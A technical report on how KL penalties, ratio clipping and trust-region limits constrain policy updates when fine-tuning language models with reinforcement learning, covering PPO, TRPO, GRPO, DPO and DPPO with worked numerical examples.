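# Implicit and explicit KL constraints in policy optimisation for language model alignment

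## What does it mean to limit how far a language model moves in training?

A KL constraint limits how far training can move a language model's probabilities from those of an earlier version of the model. Developers use these limits late in training, when they adjust a model that already writes fluent text to score higher on some measure of quality, such as people's preferences between answers or the share of mathematics problems it gets right. The measure is usually imperfect, and the adjustment relies on samples that go out of date as the model changes. Both problems get worse the further the model moves. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who in 1951 introduced the divergence that most of these methods use to measure this distance.

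Some methods set the maximum distance as a number and enforce it. In others, the limit results indirectly from a setting for some other quantity. The choice affects how stable training is, how much protection developers have against flaws in the reward, and whether someone reading the settings can tell how far the model might move.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, uses the word policy for any rule that gives probabilities to actions. For a language model the action is the next token $y_t$, the situation $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens before $y_t$, and the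 policy is the set of probabilities $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

A policy is therefore also a distribution over complete responses. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can produce about $10^{113}$ different responses of 24 tokens.

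### Where the reward comes from

Training by reward needs a score for each response. When quality is a matter of judgement, the score starts from preference data, which records which responses people preferred. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed paid labellers four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. Training increased $e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, where $y_b$ is the continuation the labeller chose, so chosen continuations came to score higher than the others. For stylistic tasks, 5,000 such choices were enough. Reinforcement learning against this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

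A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it learned from, and those choices are noisy. On a sentiment task, two researchers on Ziegler's team picked the same best continuation out of four about 62% of the time, and a researcher and a hired labeller did so 44% of the time. The reward model also learns from a particular kind of text, often samples from the language model before reinforcement learning, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations.

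In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward instead, which is called a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly this way, using one program to run code and another to compare answers (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0 (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

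### From reward to update

To turn scores into changes in the model, most methods use the policy gradient. The model writes a batch of responses, each response gets its reward, and the optimiser shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage: how much better the response or token scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Without the baseline, a batch whose rewards all lay between 7 and 9 would push every sampled token upwards, the worst responses included. Subtracting a suitable baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was and reduces its noise.

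In the standard setup for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the dominant algorithm for this work, the baseline comes from a value model, a separate network usually about as large as the policy. The value model has to predict the final reward from a half-written response, which is hard when the second half may revise the first. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek developed, replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of several responses that the policy generates for the same prompt.

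Suppose a model writes eight solutions to one problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the group, here 0.433, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a solution receives the same advantage. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

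The policy gradient update does not itself limit how far the policy moves. As long as some responses score higher than others, the gradient keeps pushing the policy toward the higher-scoring ones, however far it has already moved. A limit must be added to the method, and most ways of adding one require a measure of the distance between two policies.

### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average, over samples from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

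$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt to which only two next tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the trained policy from the original is

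$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats}$$

Total variation distance is a simpler measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the probability mass that has moved. In the example it is $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. Unlike KL, which is unbounded, it never exceeds 1. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}$, means that a cap on KL also caps total variation. For example, capping KL at 0.02 nats keeps the moved mass at or below 0.1.

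KL is not symmetric. Putting the original model's probabilities first in the same example gives 0.223 nats instead of 0.193. The gap widens when rare tokens are involved. If the original probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and training levels them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence averaged over the trained policy's samples (reverse KL) is 1.61 nats, while the divergence averaged over the original model's samples (forward KL) is only 0.64. Reverse KL thus heavily penalises writing what the original model would hardly ever have written. Lambert also points this out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. Forward KL is larger in the opposite case, where the trained policy abandons something the original often wrote. The penalties in common use are reverse KL, partly because the samples they need come from the model in training, which is generating text anyway.

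For whole responses the divergence builds up token by token. The probability of a response is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio between two policies is a sum over positions. Given the tokens before a position, the average of that position's term is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Hence, for a trained policy $\pi$ and an original policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

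A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the responses and whether the figure is per token or per response. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token is too small to notice at any one position, but it adds up to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. An average log-ratio of 10 corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues also used 10 nats in one experiment, but their continuations were only 24 tokens long, so the figure was about 0.4 nats per token.

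Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so in practice the sequence-level KL divergence is estimated from samples, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The simplest estimate averages the log-ratio over a few responses. It is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. The divergence at a single position can be computed exactly because it only requires a sum over the vocabulary. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compute it at each position of the sampled responses and add up the results. Their estimate is also unbiased and is never noisier than the simplest one.

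### The sampling policy

The distance is always between the policy in training and one of two earlier versions of the model, which serve different purposes.

The sampling policy, which many papers write as $\mu$ or $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, is the version that generated the current batch of responses. In real systems it differs from the current policy, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. First, developers split each batch into several smaller ones and take a step on each, to get more out of samples that take a lot of compute to generate, so by the second step the samples come from an older policy. Second, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model produce slightly different probabilities even when they load identical parameters. If neither applied, the two policies would be the same at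 every step.

Samples from an earlier policy can be used to improve the current one if each is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. For a whole response, this weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The product is unmanageable for long responses because a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000, and a few such responses would outweigh the rest of the batch. Algorithms therefore use a simpler objective that sums the per-token ratios, each multiplied by its advantage. This objective closely matches the true change in reward near the sampling policy and becomes less accurate further away. Qi and colleagues derive an error bound that grows with the square of the largest total variation distance between the policies at any position, and roughly with the square of the response length.

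The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy that its samples can still be used to predict what an update will do. If an update leaves this region, the optimiser's objective can rise while the real reward falls, and the next batch is then sampled from a worse model. This instability can occur even when the reward function is perfect.

### The reference policy

The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. Divergence from it measures how far the policy has drifted over the whole of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, argues on statistical grounds for staying near the reference policy, where the reward model learned to score outputs and the quality of the language is known to be reasonable.

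The practice is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from control theory in *Sequence Tutor*, where "KL control" means maximising a reward while penalising deviation from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory, with a frozen copy of the original network as the prior. For comparison, they trained one model on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, equivalent to a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give. Judged by that measure, the model had lost nearly everything the original network had learned from real songs. Listeners found melodies from the models with a prior more pleasing than those from the network trained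 only on songs, so the prior had not prevented useful change. In a second experiment, on molecules, the reward had loopholes (endless chains of carbon atoms scored well), which the team closed by adding penalties by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the same idea to language models and human preferences in 2019. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

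in which the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. They gave three reasons for the second term. It rewards variety in the output, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. It also supplied coherence, which their labellers were not judging, since the instructions asked only about style. For sentiment, labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained in this way to those of the original in 88% of cases. When the team instead removed the penalty and trained on an automatic score for positive sentiment, two separate samples for the same passage both read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The text had lost its variety along with its sense. This is an illustration, with a crude classifier as the reward, and does not show how common such collapse is. It does show that a high score and readable text can come apart completely.

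Limiting each update does not limit total drift. Fifty updates that each move at most 0.01 of the probability mass at some position can together move as much as 0.5. The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that the policy can diverge far from the initial reference over thousands of training steps. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest policy, which gives the model room to explore but means that the penalty no longer measures drift from the starting point. A limit on total drift still allows large single updates, since a model allowed to move 10 nats from its reference could move all 10 in one bad step.

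### Implicit and explicit limits

A limit on either distance is implicit when it results from a setting that is not itself an amount of divergence. It is explicit when someone specifies the permitted divergence, or a required level of reward, and the algorithm is built to meet it. With the two reference points, this gives four cases.

| Distance measured from | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
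| Sampling policy (limits each update) | Ratio clipping | Measured trust region |
| Reference policy (limits total drift) | KL penalty with a fixed β | KL budget |

PPO uses ratio clipping, and GRPO inherits it. Once a token's probability ratio has left a set interval, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction being rewarded, the token stops contributing to the gradient. The interval bounds the ratio for one sampled token, and how much divergence that allows depends on the rest of the distribution. A measured trust region caps the divergence itself. PPO's predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), worked this way, and the more recent *TROLL* (2025) requires the KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions to stay below a stated bound at every token of the output.

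A fixed KL penalty discourages drift but doesn't set a limit on it. The final divergence depends on how much reward the model can gain by moving, and partly on chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. With a KL budget, the developer chooses the amount of divergence, say 10 nats, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on the penalty during training to meet it.

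Many papers call the KL penalty "explicit" because it is a visible term deliberately added to the objective. Lambert does so in his textbook and in his lecture slides, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. In this report, however, a fixed penalty counts as implicit, because setting β to 0.05 does not set a limit in nats on how far the model may move. The usual terms for limits on single updates already fit this definition. Qi and colleagues describe clipping as an implicit trust-region constraint, and Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe TRPO's constraint as explicit in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*.

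Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also limits total drift implicitly. It trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It uses no separate reward model, and in its basic form the model generates no text during training. For each response, the loss uses the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, and training raises this ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A coefficient β again controls how strongly the preferences pull the policy away from the reference. But DPO has no sampling policy to stay close to, and its loss doesn't measure divergence on text the model itself would write, so any closeness to the reference has to come from the fixed pairs.

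A single training run can combine several of these limits. For R1, DeepSeek used a version of GRPO that limits each update with ratio clipping and total drift with a KL penalty, both of which are implicit limits. Many later recipes for training on verifiable rewards still limit each update but drop the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the main concern in 2026 for models that use tools over many turns is drift from the sampling policy.

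## Does PPO's clipping keep each update small?

PPO's clipping discourages large updates but does not prevent them. Once a sampled token's probability has changed by a set proportion, clipping removes the incentive to change it further. It does not reverse the change, and it applies only to the sampled token, not to the others the model could have written at that position. Clipping is a substitute for TRPO's limit on measured KL divergence and takes less computation. TRPO's limit is based on a proof that small enough updates improve the policy.

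### The bound behind TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on how much an update improves the expected reward $J$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the sampling policy, $\pi$ is the updated policy, and $L_\mu(\pi)$ is the gain estimated from the old samples by weighting each advantage by its probability ratio. The largest total variation distance between the policies at any position is $\alpha$, and the largest absolute advantage is $A_{\max}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less.

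The possible error grows with the square of the distance between the policies because an error requires them to choose different tokens at least twice. If both policies write a response from the same stream of random numbers, and their total variation distance is at most $\alpha$ everywhere, the draws can be arranged so that they disagree at any given position with probability at most $\alpha$. The predicted gain accounts correctly for the first disagreement but not for later ones, which occur in text the sampling policy did not write. The chance of two disagreements is of the order of $\alpha^2$. Halving an update therefore roughly halves the predicted gain but quarters the possible error, so a small enough step in a direction with positive predicted gain must help, provided the advantages are accurate.

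By Pinsker's inequality, the bound still holds if $\alpha^2$ is replaced by the largest KL at any position. TRPO instead uses the average KL over the sampling policy's tokens. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which restates the bound for verifiable rewards, notes that the bound also holds with the KL in the opposite direction, because Pinsker's inequality applies to both.

Language model training usually has no discounting, and with $\gamma = 1$ the original error term is infinite. Qi and colleagues' bound, mentioned earlier, has a finite error term, $2\xi T(T-1)\alpha^2$, for responses of at most $T$ tokens, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. For rewards of 0 or 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, that is about two million times $\alpha^2$, which exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward, once $\alpha$ passes 0.0007. The theorem gives a good reason to keep updates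 small, but not a practical step size. A second version of their bound uses the expected sum of the distances over a response, so one badly shifted position no longer determines the bound.

### From TRPO to PPO

One could apply the bound by maximising the predicted gain minus the KL term. In the TRPO experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99, which makes the penalty 39,600 $A_{\max}$ per nat. A shift of 0.01 nats at every position would add a penalty of 396 $A_{\max}$ and could raise the predicted gain by at most about 14 $A_{\max}$, so the optimiser would take far smaller steps.

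Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the KL penalty with a constraint. TRPO maximises the predicted gain subject to an average KL of at most $\delta$, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments. They used the average over positions because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every possible prefix. The original proof does not cover the average, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gave a worst-case bound on the performance such a step can lose.

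To take one step, TRPO computes the gradient $g$ of the predicted gain and approximates the KL by a quadratic function of the parameter change. The coefficients of that function form the Fisher information matrix $F$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. The best direction is $s = F^{-1}g$, and the longest step that the KL limit $\delta$ permits in that direction is $\sqrt{2\delta / s^{\top}Fs}$ times $s$. Because the quadratic is an approximation, TRPO then checks the actual KL and the predicted gain, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

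The largest network in the paper had 33,500 parameters, so $F$ would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building $F$ by using an iterative method that needs only its products with vectors. About ten products per update were enough, each taking roughly as much computation as a gradient. Computing them on a tenth of the data reduced the total to about one extra gradient computation per update.

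In the TRPO experiments, limiting the KL worked better than penalising it with a fixed weight. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. The version with a fixed penalty weight never learned to hop or walk forward, even with the best of several step sizes. On a pole-balancing task small enough for a limit on the maximum KL, learning was somewhat slower with that stricter limit than with a limit on the average KL.

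At that scale, TRPO had bigger obstacles than the arithmetic. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) objected that TRPO was complicated and did not work with networks that contain random noise or share parameters between the policy and the value model. They wanted a method that could take many small steps on each batch with an ordinary gradient optimiser. Qi and colleagues add that TRPO's second-order information, the curvature in $F$, is difficult to scale for language models.

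### The clipped objective, case by case

PPO keeps the predicted gain but changes how each token contributes to it. Write $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid s_t)/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability ratio. The objective is

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearer end of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

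For a token with an advantage of 1, a ratio of 1.3 gives an unclipped term of 1.3 and a clipped term of 1.2. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. At a ratio of 0.7 the terms are 0.7 and 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the token's probability. If the advantage is −1, a ratio of 0.7 gives −0.7 and −0.8, and the gradient vanishes because the minimum is the clipped term. A ratio of 1.3 gives −1.3 and −1.2, so the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

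| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the token | Gradient raises the token | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the token | Gradient lowers the token |

When a token's probability ratio has moved far in the wrong direction, its gradient remains and pushes the ratio back. Schulman and colleagues accurately say that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the interval.

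Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose that, in the earlier example where "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, the model samples "yes" and the advantage is 1. On the first step after sampling, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping is inactive and only the optimiser's settings determine how far the probability moves. A step that raises the probability to 0.73 takes the ratio to 1.46. The sample then contributes no gradient, so nothing in the objective brings the ratio back to 1.2. In a real network, the ratio may rise further because all tokens share the same parameters, so gradients from other tokens can also raise the probability of this one.

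### How much divergence ε allows

Suppose that every token in the vocabulary, sampled or not, did have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Total variation distance is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens from the sampling policy, so it could not exceed 0.1. The KL divergence in TRPO's direction is the average of $-\ln \rho$. Since the ratios must average 1, the extreme case has half the probability at each end of the interval:

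$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) \le -\tfrac12 \ln(0.8 \times 1.2) \approx 0.0204 \text{ nats per token}$$

Even this would be a loose limit for long responses, because it allows about 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. A total variation distance of 0.1 makes the error term in Qi's first bound about 20,000, for a reward that never exceeds 1. The PPO paper reports a measured KL of about 0.02 after the first update, but only on one task, a simulated hopping robot.

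PPO's clipping does not guarantee a small update, because it checks only the token that the model sampled. Qi and colleagues describe the ratio for that token as a single-sample estimate of an average over the whole vocabulary, and their example shows that the estimate can be far off. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100. If its advantage is positive, PPO removes its gradient, although only about 0.01 of the probability mass has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is just inside the clipping interval, so PPO keeps its full gradient even though 0.19 of the mass has moved.

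The gap is similar in nats. With all the other tokens treated as a single alternative, the first change is 0.0095 nats and the second is 0.18, which is 19 times as large and almost nine times the supposed ceiling of 0.0204. The ceiling fails because the lost 0.19 of probability went to the other tokens. Their combined probability rose from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20, but the sampling policy picks one of them only 1% of the time.

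Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the upper limit also favours tokens that are already common. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the limit, while one with probability 0.0001 can gain only 0.00002. The upper limit never applies to tokens with probabilities above about 0.83, since no probability can exceed 1. If the limit held exactly, a token would need 26 successive batches to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the model would have to sample it in each one.

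The mismatch between generation and training software also affects rare tokens most. Qi and colleagues found that, on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, this mismatch made the ratio highly volatile for low-probability tokens, while total variation distance stayed stable. Clipping can therefore drop a rare token's gradient even when the policy has hardly changed.

### Earlier doubts, and what the clipping rate reveals

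Researchers had questioned PPO's trust region before PPO became standard for language models. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites TRGPPO (2019) and Truly PPO (2020) as showing that ratio clipping can fail to control updates. In the Truly PPO paper, Wang, He and Tan showed that PPO neither keeps the ratio strictly within its interval nor enforces a well-defined trust region. Their alternative checks the KL divergence instead of the ratio. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO to details of the code, such as how it scales rewards and lowers the learning rate over time. PPO's better scores were therefore poor evidence that clipping controls updates better than TRPO's constraint.

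There is a proven link between KL and clipping, but it runs in one direction. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, bound the chance that a sampled token's ratio lies at or beyond the ends of the interval:

$$\Pr\big(|\rho - 1| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \frac{2 D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu, \pi)}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)}}{\varepsilon}$$

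The first step uses Markov's inequality and the second uses Pinsker's. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping affects at most 10% of tokens when the divergence is 0.0002 nats. At 0.02 nats, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative.

A small divergence thus makes clipping rare, but clipping can also be rare when the divergence is not small. When the common token in Qi's example falls from 0.99 to 0.80, at least 99% of samples at that position have a ratio inside the interval, yet the KL is 0.18 nats. Someone who monitored only the share of clipped tokens would therefore barely notice the change.

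Su and colleagues also prove that PPO with clipping converges under certain conditions, one of which is a limit on the KL from the sampling policy. They assume this limit rather than derive it from clipping. Many implementations try to enforce it separately by stopping updates on a batch once the measured KL passes a threshold. Narrowing the clipping interval is not a substitute for the limit. For a given KL limit, the clipping term in their error bound grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so a very small $\varepsilon$ weakens the guarantee, though the actual error need not grow in the same way.

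### How the two clip limits change entropy

Clipping also affects how varied the model's text is. The entropy of a next-token distribution, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. Training on verifiable rewards often drives entropy down fast, which is called entropy collapse. The model then gives much the same response every time, so the rewards within a group hardly differ and GRPO gets little training signal. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, counters this with asymmetric clipping, which makes the upper clipping parameter $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ larger than the lower one, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$.

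Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that clipping mostly affected low-probability tokens over the first ten steps of a GRPO run. The upper limit blocks increases in the probability of such tokens in correct responses, which would have spread the distribution out. The lower limit blocks further decreases in wrong responses, which would have concentrated it. In their runs, moving the upper limit further from 1 slowed or reversed the loss of entropy, and moving the lower limit further from 1 made the loss worse.

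*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves the same pattern for a simplified policy. The proof requires one token to dominate at each position, which is usually true of trained language models. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 steps. Clipping had no such effect in a randomly initialised network, whose distributions are nearly uniform.

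To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, Park's team trained models on random rewards, which contain no information about the answers. Entropy still fell when both clipping values were 0.2, because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Chen and colleagues also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, and they show that it provides no meaningful learning signal of its own. Park's team then ran a test with real rewards and a standard optimiser, copying a model after one update and changing only the clipping in the next. In that step, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 and the upper limit reduced it by 0.0016.

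The effect on mathematical performance is less clear. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three ways, with three runs of each, and tested it on four sets of problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

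Without the upper limit, the model solved a wider range of problems but was no more accurate on a typical attempt. Results also varied more between runs. On MATH500, one of the four sets, the standard deviation of the first measure across the three runs was 1.2 percentage points with both limits, 11.3 without the upper limit and 14.4 without the lower one. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but this fits the view that clipping makes training steadier and somewhat reduces variety.

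Changing $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ therefore affects the variety of the model's responses as well as the size of its updates. Entropy also depends on the reward. Removing only the upper limit raised entropy under random rewards, but entropy still fell under real rewards because training suppresses wrong lines of reasoning.

### The case for clipping

The best controlled evidence for clipping is in the PPO paper. It compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. The average score was −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, so some control over updates was clearly essential. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed KL penalty toward the sampling policy and 0.74 for the best penalty that adjusted its weight toward a target KL. The advantage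 of clipping over a KL penalty was smaller and depended on $\varepsilon$, since clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ scored only 0.70. The policies were tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units.

Clipping requires almost no extra computation because PPO already computes each sampled token's probability ratio. It adds only a comparison and a minimum, which take a few lines of code and no second-order information. Computing an exact divergence requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 1,000-token response and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 50 million numbers from each policy, compared with 1,000 for clipping.

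Clipping has also worked at scale. Wu and colleagues, who propose an alternative, call PPO the de facto choice for large-scale training, and DeepSeek trained R1 with the same clipping rule inside GRPO. Such runs show that clipping is compatible with good results, but not how much it contributed, because other settings also limit the updates. The learning rate is usually below 0.0001, and R1's training also included a KL penalty toward a reference policy. A stronger argument for clipping is that it needs little compute and memory. Alternatives have to limit their resource use too. For example, DPPO, which Qi and colleagues propose in place of ratio clipping, approximates the divergence from a few token probabilities to save memory.

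## What changes when each update is limited by a measured divergence?

Ratio clipping acts mostly on rare tokens, whereas a limit on measured divergence leaves most of those tokens alone and acts when a common token gains or loses a lot of probability. In most published comparisons, the model learns faster with the divergence limit, and in some it avoids a collapse that occurs with clipping. But most of these methods do not enforce their stated limit. Like clipping, they only remove the incentive to move further, and several estimate the divergence from a single token.

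### DPPO's mask

PPO's clipping amounts to a mask that multiplies each token's contribution by 1 or 0. Qi and colleagues kept the mask and changed the test that sets it to 0. Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), maximises

$$L^{\text{DPPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t M_t\, \rho_t\, \hat{A}_t\Big], \qquad M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_t > \delta \text{ and } \hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

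where $D_t$ is the divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at position $t$, either total variation distance or $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The product $\hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1)$ is positive when training is raising a token that is already more likely than when the model sampled it, or lowering one that is already less likely. DPPO therefore drops a token's gradient only if the policy has moved by more than $\delta$ at that position and the update would push the token further the same way. Gradients that pull the token back always remain. Putting $|\rho_t - 1|$ in place of $D_t$ gives PPO again.

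In their main experiments, Qi and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.15 or 0.2 for total variation and to 0.05 nats for KL. These values come from trial runs and are far too large for the improvement bound to guarantee anything over a long response.

### Estimating the divergence from a few tokens

To avoid storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary, DPPO merges tokens into groups and compares the groups' total probabilities. The binary approximation has two groups, the sampled token and everything else:

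$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\text{bin}} = |\mu(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)|$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{bin}} = \mu(y_t \mid s_t) \log \frac{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)} + \big(1 - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)\big) \log \frac{1 - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)}{1 - \pi(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The top-K approximation keeps separate entries for the $K$ tokens that are likeliest under the sampling policy, adds the sampled token if it is missing, and merges the rest into one entry. If $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the resulting list,

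$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\text{top-K}} = \frac12 \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_t} |\mu(a \mid s_t) - \pi(a \mid s_t)|, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{top-K}} = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_t} \mu(a \mid s_t) \log \frac{\mu(a \mid s_t)}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}$$

Both approximations are lower bounds on the true divergence, because merging tokens ignores any probability that moves between them. For total variation, this follows from the triangle inequality, because the absolute change in a group's total probability cannot exceed the sum of its members' absolute changes. For KL, it follows from the log-sum inequality, which implies that adding probabilities before comparing them never increases the divergence.

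Suppose the sampled token's probability stays at 0.5 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The binary approximation gives a divergence of zero, although the true total variation distance is 0.3 and the true KL is 0.42 nats. Top-K with $K = 2$ would detect the swap. When $D_t > \delta$ in DPPO's mask, the true divergence is also above $\delta$, but the mask can miss a large change.

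The threshold also matters in the earlier two-token example. The rare token's rise is far below every threshold that Qi and colleagues used, so DPPO keeps a gradient that PPO would drop. The common token's fall is 0.19 in total variation, or 0.18 nats in KL, so DPPO drops that token's gradient with a total variation threshold of 0.15 or a KL threshold of 0.05. With a total variation threshold of 0.2, which the team used in most of its large runs with that measure, DPPO keeps the full gradient, as PPO does.

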